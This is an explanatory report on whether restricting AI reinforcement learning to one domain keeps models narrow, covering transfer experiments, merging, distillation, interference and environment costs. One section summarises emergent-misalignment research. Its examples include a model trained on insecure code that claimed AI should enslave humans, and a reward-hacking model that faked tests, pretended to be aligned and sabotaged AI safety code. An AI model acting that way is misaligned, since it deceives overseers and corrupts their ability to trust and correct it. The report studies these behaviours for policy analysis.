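Gemma and the Qwen model differ in more than family. Gemma's makers had already trained it to follow instructions, while the Qwen model came straight from pretraining. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less to transfer. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but it does show that a developer can't assume a result for one model will hold for another.

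Of the skills outside the trained domain, planning matters most for keeping training narrow, and the Qwen results on it are unfavourable. The Qwen model's score on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, rose by nearly 12 points after training on mathematics alone, and it tended to keep rising as that training continued. Within the range that Cheng and colleagues fitted, each doubling of computing power was associated with about three more points, though they found that such trends predicted later planning and coding scores less reliably than later mathematics scores.

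Another task, BoxNet, asks a model to write a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets. In one problem, the model has to deliver red, blue and green boxes, and must move the blue one to a neighbouring square first. Mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single try from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. With 1,024 tries at each problem, the number it solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 out of 100.

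Gemma's results on BoxNet were more mixed. Its success rate on a single try fell from 9.1 to 7.3 per cent, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 16 to 30. On the problem with the three boxes, the original Gemma failed every time and the mathematics-trained version succeeded in 749 of 1,024 tries, a large improvement in planning from training that contained no planning tasks. One of the original's failed plans delivered only the red box, while the trained model's plan included the preliminary move and delivered all three.

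These results show that some skills learned from mathematics transfer to other tasks, but not that training on mathematics turns a model into a competent planner. BoxNet is a puzzle in a tiny closed world, and a success rate of 10 per cent is poor.

Some apparent failures of transfer are also weak evidence about ability, including some that resemble the gap the policy needs. Qwen's score for using tools fell by about eight points, and Cheng and colleagues describe one of the errors, on a prompt that asks for facts about axolotls, a kind of salamander. The base model makes the one correct tool call and stops. The mathematics-trained model makes the same call, but then invents further conversation and repeats the call, so the grader marks it wrong. A developer could probably fix that with a small amount of training on when to stop. The model that imitated mathematics solutions scored zero on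 a science benchmark where the base model had scored 42.2, which also suggests a problem with the form or length of its answers more than a loss of all its scientific ability.

### How training can change a model's choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain their mixed results with a simple mathematical model of RL. In their account, a language model answers a problem by choosing a strategy, such as working through the algebra or searching every case, and then carrying it out. RL mostly changes how often the model chooses each strategy. Training on one domain improves performance in another when both reward the same strategies, and harms it when the training favours strategies that don't work in the other domain.

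Their theorem describes where this process ends. For a new problem, each strategy receives support from every training problem that it solves, and training problems more similar to the new one (as the model represents them) count for more. The strategies with the most support survive, and the rest disappear. The survivors keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model. The probability of choosing a strategy that works is then:

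probability after RL = (base probability of the surviving strategies that work) ÷ (base probability of all the surviving strategies)

Suppose a base model is given a planning problem and uses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Only A and C solve the problem, so the model succeeds with probability 0.7. The effect of training on mathematics depends on which strategies work best on the mathematics problems.

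| Strategies the training favours | Surviving strategies that work | All surviving strategies | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| A and B equally | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| B only | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and C equally | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The same base model can therefore get slightly worse at planning, lose the ability to do it, or become perfect at it, although none of the training problems involved planning. The same training can also affect two base models differently. If another model started with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, training that favoured A and B equally would reduce its success from 0.7 to 0.25, compared with 0.625 for the first model.

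In the table, choosing a good strategy counts as success. If A works nine times out of ten and C only half the time, the base model succeeds with probability 0.55. Making A and C more likely by the same factor raises this only to about 0.79, because the model still makes mistakes in carrying them out.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The list of strategies is fixed and finite, and the base model gives each one a nonzero probability. The model's internal representations of the training problems are independent of one another, and the model can fit all the right answers. Training continues until it converges, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model. Calculating whether the model succeeds, and not just which strategy it chooses, also requires that training not change how well it carries out each strategy on the new problem.

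Real training does not meet these conditions exactly. Training for 200 steps will usually weaken a strategy without removing it, so the zero in the table is an extreme case. The theorem also can't show whether RL ever teaches a model something new, because its fixed list of strategies rules that out.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the pattern by sampling 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after mathematics training. Another AI model sorted the responses by strategy. The results roughly matched the theorem's prediction. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used only one in all 16 responses.

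About 13 per cent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these strategies might be new, but 16 responses are too few to tell. A strategy that the base model uses in 5 per cent of its responses would be missing from a set of 16 about 44 per cent of the time.

If this account is right, a developer cannot judge how narrow the training is from the subject of the problems. Breaking a task into steps and checking what has to happen first help with a long proof, but also with moving boxes or running a company. To judge how narrow the training is, a developer would need to know which strategies the mathematics problems reward and which ones dangerous planning requires, and nobody has a list of either.

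The account also implies that the base model already had the abilities. The base Qwen model solved 3.8 per cent of BoxNet problems on a single try, but it solved 34 per cent at least once in 1,024 tries. Anyone able to check the plans automatically could therefore solve about a third of the problems by generating a thousand plans for each and keeping one that worked. Single-try tests would greatly overstate the safety margin.

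### Transfer to and from agent tasks

Most of these experiments test models on questions they can answer in one go, not on work that takes many steps. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in the other direction, from tasks with many steps to questions answered in one go. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 100 simple games in which it had to navigate, collect things and avoid dangers over many moves. For comparison, they trained two more copies with the same method, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 coding problems.

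All the copies then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that includes algebra, graphs and logic. The base model solved 56.0 per cent. Training on code raised that to 59.0, mathematics to 62.3 and games to 63.5. Games led mathematics by only 1.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for chance variation in the test questions but not in the training, and each kind of training was run only once, so the order of the top two could easily change. The gain of more than six points from just 100 mathematics problems is harder to dismiss as chance, and it is another case of narrow practice improving a model on tasks it had never practised.

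Training on games did not help with more practical agent work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave the base model and the game-trained model real software faults to repair, with up to 50 turns per fault. On one set of 500 faults, the success rate was 9.6 per cent for the base model and 7.2 per cent for the game-trained model. On another set of 576, the rates were 8.0 and 8.9 per cent. Neither difference was clear enough to count as an effect. Scores on recent mathematics competitions also stayed almost the same, at about 78 per cent.

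This is fairly good news for the policy, since practice at acting over many steps in 100 different games did not make a model better at acting in a code repository. But a model that repairs fewer than one fault in ten may lack the basic skills the work requires, and better planning would not raise its score until it had them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite a 2025 study, *lmgame-Bench*, in which RL on the puzzle games Tetris or Sokoban (where the player pushes boxes to targets in the right order) improved performance on planning problems and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Transfer to agent work may depend on how closely the new task resembles the one used in training, and on whether the model was already close to being able to do the new task.

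### What these experiments cannot measure

The trained models had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, and their RL runs were short. The GlyphBench policies trained for about 100 updates, and Cheng and colleagues extended their longest runs to 350 steps. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra play one of their games, and it earned about half of the possible reward, but the model they trained had only four billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that gave a leading commercial model a full-scale course of RL in mathematics alone.

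None of the studies measured strategic awareness. ACPBench and BoxNet test reasoning about plans within a small world with stated rules, so a model could do well on both without representing its own situation.

A more basic problem is that transfer measures change, while danger depends on the level a model reaches. Mathematics training lowered Gemma's planning score from 69.3 to 65.0 and raised Qwen's from 54.3 to 66.1, so the two models finished about a point apart. A developer who reported only the changes could describe Gemma as a success for narrow training, even though it plans about as well as Qwen.

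The flat results for the 72-billion-parameter model have the same limitation, because the model kept the broad abilities it had gained from pretraining. For a small base model, adding nothing to those abilities may be enough for safety. But as base models improve, they start with stronger abilities, so the same policy leaves a smaller safety margin.

### Bad dispositions can spread from narrow training

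Several experiments suggest that narrow training can give a model a tendency to deceive or ignore instructions well outside the training domain, even when it teaches the model little that is useful there. Unlike a skill, which helps only with tasks it fits, such a tendency can show up in almost any task.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When they asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions, and the effect was weaker in the open models they tested.

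The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When users in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, the model stayed well behaved. The most likely explanation is that the model learned something about what sort of assistant it was. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too, and pretraining text contains many examples of how malicious characters talk.

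*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, in models as small as half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, found the effect after RL as well as imitation. It also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour, so at least in these cases the damage was easy to repair once someone had noticed it.

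In all of these studies, the researchers deliberately chose bad training material. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a case closer to what might happen by accident. Its paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. In a coding environment, for instance, the model might write a program that quits early so that the tests appear to have passed.

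The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it with RL on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they chose because the tricks worked there. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including pretending to be aligned and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

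Anthropic's team also found that telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in that setting mostly prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. This fits the explanation that the model infers its own character from what it does. The experiment probably overstates how often the problem would arise naturally, because the researchers picked weak environments and told the model about the tricks.

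This result is worrying for domain-bound training because the training environments were all for coding, one of the domains a developer would be most likely to permit. A developer could keep a model's RL entirely within code, succeed in limiting what it learns to do elsewhere, and still produce a model that is untrustworthy everywhere. Broad training has the same weakness and needs many more graders, each of which may have flaws, so the result does not favor training general agents.

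Even training on correct mathematics can slightly change a model's behaviour. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's score on one test of whether it refuses harmful requests fell from 74.0 to 66.3 after RL on mathematics, and Gemma's fell from 77.1 to 75.9. The training gave no reward for refusing, and nothing suggests that either model had become malicious. A mathematics-only policy should still be less exposed to reward hacking than a code-only one, because a model has fewer ways to fake a correct final number than to fake a passing test.

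## How quickly mixed training, merging and distillation close the gap

If skills don't transfer from mathematics to other work, a developer can still train the missing skills directly. A transfer gap therefore protects people only if the extra training is difficult or expensive, or if it damages the model's existing skills. Several teams tested this in 2026 by training small models in three to five domains together, one after another or separately.

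### One objective with different weights

RL in a single domain tries to raise the model's expected reward, which is the average score its attempts would earn on tasks from that domain. With several domains, the developer can maximise a weighted sum:

J(θ) = w₁R₁(θ) + w₂R₂(θ) + ... + wₙRₙ(θ)

Here θ stands for all the numbers in the model that training adjusts, R₁ is the expected reward in domain 1, and w₁ is how much that domain counts. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A developer that trains only on mathematics gives it a weight of 1 and every other domain 0. If the developer wants to exclude only hacking, it can set that weight to 0 and divide the total among the other domains as it likes.

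Giving office tasks even a small weight in training can change which model the training favours. Suppose model A would score 0.80 on mathematics and 0.10 on office tasks, while model B would score 0.78 and 0.50. With all the weight on mathematics, A scores higher. If mathematics has a weight of 0.88 and office tasks 0.12, A's total is 0.716 and B's is 0.746, so training favours the broader model.

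Developers usually set these weights by choosing how often to draw tasks from each domain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, used a mixture of 25 per cent mathematics, 22 per cent science, 22 per cent code, 19 per cent instruction following and 12 per cent tool use in a simulated workplace. Each task goes to the grader for its domain, and the rule for updating the model is the same as in a mathematics-only run. Broadening a model therefore requires new tasks, graders and sampling weights, but no new training method.

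Before RL starts, the model must also succeed at the new tasks occasionally. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which could hardly write well-formed code or a valid tool call, so it first trained the model to imitate about 14 million worked examples. On BFCL v3, a benchmark of calling software tools, imitation raised the score from 29.7 to 50.1, and RL on workplace tasks then raised it to 59.1. More than two-thirds of the improvement came before any RL, so a rule covering only RL would have missed most of it.

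### Training on everything at once

After that imitation stage, the same researchers trained five specialists for 400 steps each, in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. They also trained one model on all five sets of tasks together for 1,000 steps, and distilled the five specialists into a second model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before RL | Mathematics specialist | Specialist in the tested domain | Mixed model | Distilled model |
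|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 51.3 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.7 | 58.5 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 38.4 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 | Calling software tools | 50.1 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

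The mathematics specialist gained 19 points in mathematics and almost nothing in tool use, which is the kind of gap that domain-bound training depends on. The specialists in code, science and instruction following did no better with tools. The researchers suggest that this is because none of these domains involves calling a tool or responding to what it returns.

Mixed training closed the gap completely, with surprisingly few workplace tasks. They made up about 12 per cent of the mixture, so the mixed model trained on roughly 15,000 of them over its 1,000 steps, counting repeats. The tool-use specialist trained on about 51,000 and scored 1.6 points lower on the tool benchmark. Each model was tested only once, so that difference could be chance, but a large penalty for mixing would have been visible.

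Mixing also used less compute, at about 10,050 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with about 17,230 for training the five specialists and distilling them. When the researchers gave each specialist only 200 steps, so that the specialists together had as many steps as the mixed run, the merged model averaged 57.0 over nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the mixed model.

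Those averages hide some interference. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the mixed model had a higher published success rate than the mathematics specialist on 12, a lower rate on nine and the same rate on nine. From the specialist to the mixed model, the success rate rose from 5 to 55 per cent on one problem and fell from 81 to 58 per cent on another. Most of the overall gain came from four problems.

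Mixed training also made the model worse at judging its own reasoning, which the benchmark scores don't measure. The researchers asked each model whether its written reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The model's judgements scored 83.3 out of 100 before RL, but only 58.1 after mixed training. The tool-use specialist scored 91.1, and did well even in mathematics, code and science, which it had not practised during RL. These scores are not strictly comparable because each model judged different material, its own work, and the researchers tried only one wording of the question. But if the result holds up, practice with tools teaches a model a general habit of checking its reasoning, which is closer to broad planning ability than a higher score on a tool benchmark would be.

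### Adding specialists together

Merging needs no further training. For each specialist, the developer subtracts the base model's numbers from the specialist's to find what the training changed. It then adds the changes from all the specialists, scales the total and applies it to the base model. Wu and colleagues used

merged model = base model + 0.6 × (sum of the specialists' changes)

Suppose a parameter is 0.500 in the base model, and mathematics training raises it to 0.510 while tool training does not change it. The merged value is 0.506, which keeps 60 per cent of the change. If tool training had lowered the parameter to 0.490, the two changes would cancel and the merged model would lose both. Merging therefore works best when specialists have changed different parts of the model, or the same parts in the same direction.

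A merged model can outscore the specialists it was made from in their own domains, as one pair in *To Mix or To Merge* shows. The code specialist scored 65.0 and 58.9 on two versions of a programming benchmark, and the merged model scored 66.5 and 62.9. On BFCL v3, which tests tool use, the tool-use specialist scored 59.1 and the merged model scored 62.3. The second programming test has 175 problems and the model attempted each once, so the gain there amounts to seven problems. Even if all the gains were luck, merging caused no measurable loss in either domain.

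A developer that already has a specialist can add another domain quickly. Wu and colleagues trained their four-billion-parameter specialist in tool use with 700 GPU-hours on a cluster of 32 GPUs, which is about 22 hours. Merging it with other specialists takes minutes. A developer could therefore add tool use to a mathematics specialist in about a day, if the developer had the workplace tasks and the base model could already do some of them.

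How well the merged model performs depends heavily on the merging rule. Taking the plain average of the five specialists' changes, which means replacing 0.6 with 0.2 in the formula, kept only about a quarter of the specialists' average gain on the four-billion-parameter model and about a sixth on the eight-billion one. A factor of 1.0 was too high for the larger model, which wrote out long private reasoning in about two-thirds of its answers even though the researchers had configured it not to. But trying another rule takes only a few minutes of arithmetic and a round of testing, so a poor first merge would not delay a developer for long.

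Merging also requires specialists that started from the same base model, which is easy to arrange when a developer publishes its base model's weights. One group could publish a mathematics specialist and another a tool-use specialist, each following a policy of narrow training, and a third group could merge them without any training data.

### Learning from several teachers

In distillation from several specialists, the student model writes its own answer to a task. The specialist for the task's domain then computes the probability it assigns to each token the student wrote. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's.

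If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.2, the logarithm of the ratio is about +1.1, and training makes that token less likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the logarithm is −1.1 and the token becomes more likely. Distillation is fast because it scores every token this way, whereas ordinary RL gives one score to a whole answer, which can be thousands of tokens long. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the student made at least 70 per cent of its eventual gain in the first 100 of 300 steps.

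Training a student this way does not push it to outperform its teachers, because the training rewards agreement with them whether or not the answer is right. Wu and colleagues' distilled models came close to the specialists but did not beat them on average.

A cruder version of distillation needs only the teachers' finished answers. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model trained to imitate about 307,000 answers from the five specialists averaged 60.5, compared with 61.6 for the version trained on token-by-token probabilities. Anyone who can collect a specialist's answers can use this method, even if the owner keeps the specialist's weights private.

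### How much of the specialists' gain survives

Wu and colleagues compared all three routes using the same tasks and two versions of Qwen3, with four and eight billion parameters. The results are easiest to compare as the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept:

share kept = (combined model − base model) ÷ (specialist − base model)

A share of 100 per cent means one model matched the specialists, each tested in its own domain. The table applies this formula to the published scores.

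| Route | Model size | Average of eight benchmarks | Instruction following (IFBench) | Tool use (BFCL v3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 4 billion | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Merging | 4 billion | 97% | 57% | 95% |
| Distillation | 4 billion | 91% | 91% | 102% |
| Mixed training | 8 billion | 107% | 71% | 111% |
| Merging | 8 billion | 99% | 66% | 78% |
| Distillation | 8 billion | 95% | 100% | 57% |

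Every route recovered at least three-quarters of the average gain, and most recovered more than 90 per cent. The lowest percentage for tool use makes a small gap look large, because the distilled model scored 2.7 points below a specialist that had gained only 6.3.

The researchers found that training on mathematics, science and code changed the models in slightly similar directions, and that training on one tended to help the others. Instruction following was an exception because it got almost no help from the other domains. In a mixed run, progress on it depended mainly on how many instruction-following tasks the model saw.

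That shortfall may be due more to the length of the run than to a conflict between domains. The mixed model in *To Mix or To Merge* beat its specialist on IFBench with nearly the same mixture of tasks, but it trained for 1,000 steps instead of 800 and changed twice as much at each step. Wu and colleagues also report that mixed training was the slowest route but kept catching up. A developer could try to recover the missing points by training for longer or giving instruction following more weight.

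The most serious interference in the experiment also disappeared when the specialists were merged. Training the smaller model only on instruction following lowered its tool-use score from 63.9 to 54.1, but the merged model, which included the changes from that training, scored 71.8.

Combining specialists improved reliability but did not make new problems solvable, at least in mathematics. All three combined models beat the smaller base model when they had one try at each AIME problem, but with 32 tries they solved no more problems than the base model did.

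Reliability on the first attempt is still a large part of what makes an agent dangerous. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish 35 per cent of such tasks, while one with 97 per cent accuracy per step will finish 74 per cent. A person can generate 32 answers to a mathematics problem and keep the best, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't try again.

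### Where one domain damages another

Other experiments showed much more interference. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering and ended at 57.7. Its scores in code and question answering barely changed.

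They looked for the cause inside the model. RL in a single domain left between 77 and 89 per cent of the model's parameters practically unchanged, and the neurons (small computing units) that changed most were largely different for each domain. But the model often used the same neurons to answer questions in different domains. About half of the most active tenth of neurons for mathematics were also among the most active tenth for question answering. A small change from training on question answering could therefore alter a neuron that the model relied on for mathematics.

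Their mathematical account explains how a small change can do a lot of damage. Let δ be the change that later training makes to the model. The resulting increase in the mathematics loss (a measure of error) is

damage = (slope × δ) + ½ × curvature × δ²

where slope and curvature describe how the mathematics loss changes in the direction of δ, with the curvature averaged along the way. If mathematics training had nearly finished, the slope is close to zero and curvature does most of the damage. With invented numbers, a change of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss in a direction where the curvature is 1, but 0.5 where the curvature is 100.

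The same steepness can make the damage quick to repair. When the model is trained on mathematics again, each step of a simple training method removes a fixed fraction of the harmful change, and that fraction is larger where the loss is steeper. If each step removes a tenth of what remains, about 12 per cent is left after 20 steps, apart from a remainder that depends on how strongly different parts of the model interact.

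In the experiment, a short return to mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, just below the mathematics specialist's 66.8. Scores in the other three domains changed by less than a point. The researchers also repaired some of the damage without further training, by undoing the question-answering changes in about a tenth of the model's units. They chose units that both domains used and where the changes seemed to conflict. This recovered 57 per cent of the mathematics points lost to question answering and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points.

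The evidence that the repair works is stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it. The formula for recovery assumes that the loss curves upwards in the relevant directions, but the curvature was negative at two of the four points measured, including the end of question-answering training. Each result also comes from a single training run, though the same pattern of damage and recovery appeared, more weakly, in a model from another family.

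Performance can suffer even when the domains share a single run. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following, both separately and together. The mixed run did clearly worse than the separate runs in every domain except code, where the gap was smaller.

Their explanation is that consecutive updates partly undo each other. An update that helps mathematics might make a token less likely, and the next update, dominated by chat, might make it more likely again. In a controlled test, this backtracking correlated with damage, but only at 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.69). Backtracking is probably one of several causes.

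Their remedy gives one domain a larger weight at each step and discourages the model from reversing what the previous step did to that domain's tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary mixed training raised the average over the four domains only from 42.8 to 43.0, because code fell from 33.1 to 26.0 while mathematics and chat improved. The remedy raised the average to 48.2 and code to 45.3.

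Those figures are the best evidence here that careless mixing can waste most of a training run. They don't show how much of the fall in the code score was caused by training on the other domains, because the comparison includes no model of that size trained on code alone. Instruction following also scored slightly below its starting 21.0 under all five training methods that Lin and colleagues tried.

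### Whether interference is a lasting obstacle

Interference would be a lasting obstacle to general models if much of it remained after developers tried to fix it. Ding and colleagues provide the clearest measure of this. Their four specialist models, each tested in its own domain, averaged 67.3. A single model trained on one domain after another averaged 64.3, and one given ordinary mixed training averaged 65.6. The sequentially trained model that also returned briefly to mathematics averaged 66.4, which was 0.9 points below the specialists, and kept about 93 per cent of their gain over the base model.

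The largest remaining loss was 1.6 points, in code. A customer who only wanted code might notice that, but a developer would probably accept it to have one product instead of four. Otherwise, the developer could keep the specialist models separate and send each question to the right one. That avoids interference altogether, and the result may still act as one general system.

More elaborate methods sometimes help only a little. On an eight-billion-parameter base model, Lin and colleagues' method raised the average score from 35.1 with ordinary mixing to 37.4, while a much simpler method, which penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, reached 37.0. Their method was also sensitive to how the domains were weighted. With equal weights and the rest of the method unchanged, the average fell to 18.2, below the 22.4 measured before any RL.

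Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, report a similarly modest improvement. They trained two models on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, and recorded the main directions in which each stage changed the model. In later stages, they multiplied any part of an update that continued in an earlier direction by 1.2 and any part that reversed it by 0.2. This scaling added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training.

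The two models averaged 47.9 and 50.7, each about one point above the strongest competing method. Zhang and colleagues had also introduced a new way of grading chat, so the protection against interference may account for only part of the gain. Such a small gain suggests either that competing methods had already dealt with most of the interference or that this remedy misses much of what remains, but the comparison can't show which.

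On this evidence, interference is an engineering problem. It can ruin a badly planned run, and developers have to monitor every domain to notice it, but repairing the damage takes little compute compared with the original training. The main uncertainty is how much the work grows as developers add domains. Five domains form ten pairs that might conflict, and 50 domains form 1,225. In some pairs the domains would help each other, as mathematics and science do, and these experiments don't show whether that help would outweigh the conflicts.

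### From a narrow specialist to a general model

A policy that limits each training run to one domain would do little to keep the final model narrow. A company could train one specialist on mathematics, another on code and a third on office work, then merge the three in minutes. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash, two recent language models, already train separate specialists and then combine them.

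Domain-bound training would have an effect only if it covered the finished model and everything that went into it, including merged weights and teacher models. Even then, the restriction would last only as long as the developer wanted it to. Training a model in mathematics alone this year doesn't make it much harder to add tool use next year, and the mathematics specialist becomes a useful component of the broader model.

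Building a real general agent may still be harder than these experiments suggest. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, and a program could check the answers to most of the tasks. The main exceptions were creative writing and chat, where another AI model judged the responses. A developer that wanted to train negotiation or management would first need a trustworthy way to score them, and developing one could take far longer than the day of computing needed to train tool use.

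The tool-use results also come from a narrow kind of agent work. In both tool-use experiments, the models practised on one collection of about 10,000 simulated workplace tasks. Their improvement on BFCL v3, a separate benchmark, shows that the skill carried over to tools outside the training set. But calling a tool correctly is much less demanding than pursuing a plan for weeks across a company's email, accounts and staff.

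An important unknown for a policy of excluding domains is whether training in more kinds of environment improves performance in kinds the model has never seen. A direct test would train copies of a model on one, ten and 100 environments, with the same total number of tasks for each copy, and compare them on environments none of them had seen. None of these five studies varied the number of agent environments. The earlier experiment with 100 simple games comes closest, and its model improved at unfamiliar puzzles but not at repairing software. If performance on unseen environments rises with variety, a model could become competent in an excluded domain even if its developer never trained it on that domain.

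## What developers train on and what a new domain costs

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned to reason by practising on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Developers have since added many other domains. In early 2026 Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training environments about this training. Mathematics and coding tasks were still the most common. The growth was in "enterprise workflows", such as updating customer records or making slides from a brief, and in longer tasks that require an agent to use several applications before it submits anything.

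One founder expected enterprise workflows to grow explosively that year. People who sell environments benefit if others believe this, but developers' purchases fit the prediction. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 new companies selling environments and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. They also believe that Anthropic, which has concentrated on code, buys from more than a dozen suppliers and is expanding into computer use and biology. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

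### Whether poor transfer leads to broader training

One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Another interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking as a share of the work. These are impressions from people in the industry, but they are consistent with the experiments in which mathematics training barely changed coding scores.

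Poor transfer between domains may help keep systems narrow, but it also gives developers a reason to buy training tasks in more domains. Practice on mathematics doesn't make a model good at office work, so a developer that wants to sell an office assistant has to buy office tasks, which, unlike mathematics problems, need simulated applications.

NVIDIA's experience supports this inference. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company's report on one of its open models, training in a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training in all the environments together gave stable gains. NVIDIA therefore used 21 environments in one run. The report gives no figures for the regressions, so it is hard to judge how large they were or how narrow the single environments were.

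However, poor transfer is probably not the main reason developers buy office tasks. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs choose tasks that are valuable and easy to score, and office work is often both. Developers also keep buying many coding tasks, even though training on code seems to transfer better than training on mathematics.

The best recent evidence of that comes from Surge AI, a company that sells such tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks written by Surge AI's experts. In 1,000 tasks the model had to change a real software repository without breaking anything that already worked, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specific output in a command-line environment.

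After one pass through the training tasks, the model did better on all six outside benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 3, which includes work in science, hardware and media as well as software, its success rate rose from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent. On SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete systems and allows up to ten hours for each, it rose from one in 20 to five in 20, although no training task was that long.

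Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned how to finish a job. On one benchmark, half of the original model's failed attempts had passed at least 86 per cent of the tests for the requested change. The trained model was better at keeping track of every requirement, protecting what already worked and checking its own results. Those habits would be useful in almost any long task, so code is a less narrow domain than it sounds. However, the benchmarks all involve working at a computer, and Mehta and colleagues ran each one only once after training.

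They also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes transfer in the opposite direction, from coding agents to other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Both companies benefit from reporting good results. The independent experiment with 100 simple games found no transfer to software repair, though its model was far smaller.

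A developer that wants a general agent gets some of the missing skills for free if reasoning training transfers well to other domains, and can pay to train them if it doesn't. A narrow model would therefore stay narrow for commercial reasons only if transfer were poor and training in the missing domain were also expensive.

### The price of adding office work

Suppose a developer has a model trained on mathematics and code and wants to add office work. It buys 1,000 tasks and ten simulated applications, including imitations of a spreadsheet and of the messaging service Slack.

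Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL. The total is then:

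cost = tasks × (price per task + computing per task) + applications × price per application

At the lowest prices, the total is 1,000 × $2,600 plus 10 × $20,000, or $2.8 million. At the highest, it is 1,000 × $4,400 plus 10 × $300,000, or $7.4 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. Even the higher total is less than 0.04 per cent of that.

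The numbers of tasks and applications are assumptions, so the table shows how much the answer depends on them. It also includes two of the more expensive possibilities that interviewees raised: exclusive contracts, which cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, and especially complex software tasks, which can occasionally cost $20,000 each.

| Case | Tasks | Applications | Computing | Total | Share of $19bn |
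|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest prices | $0.2m | $0.2m | $2.4m | $2.8m | 0.01% |
| Highest usual prices | $2m | $3m | $2.4m | $7.4m | 0.04% |
| Highest usual prices, five times as much for exclusivity | $10m | $15m | $2.4m | $27.4m | 0.14% |
| $20,000 for every task | $20m | $3m | $2.4m | $25.4m | 0.13% |
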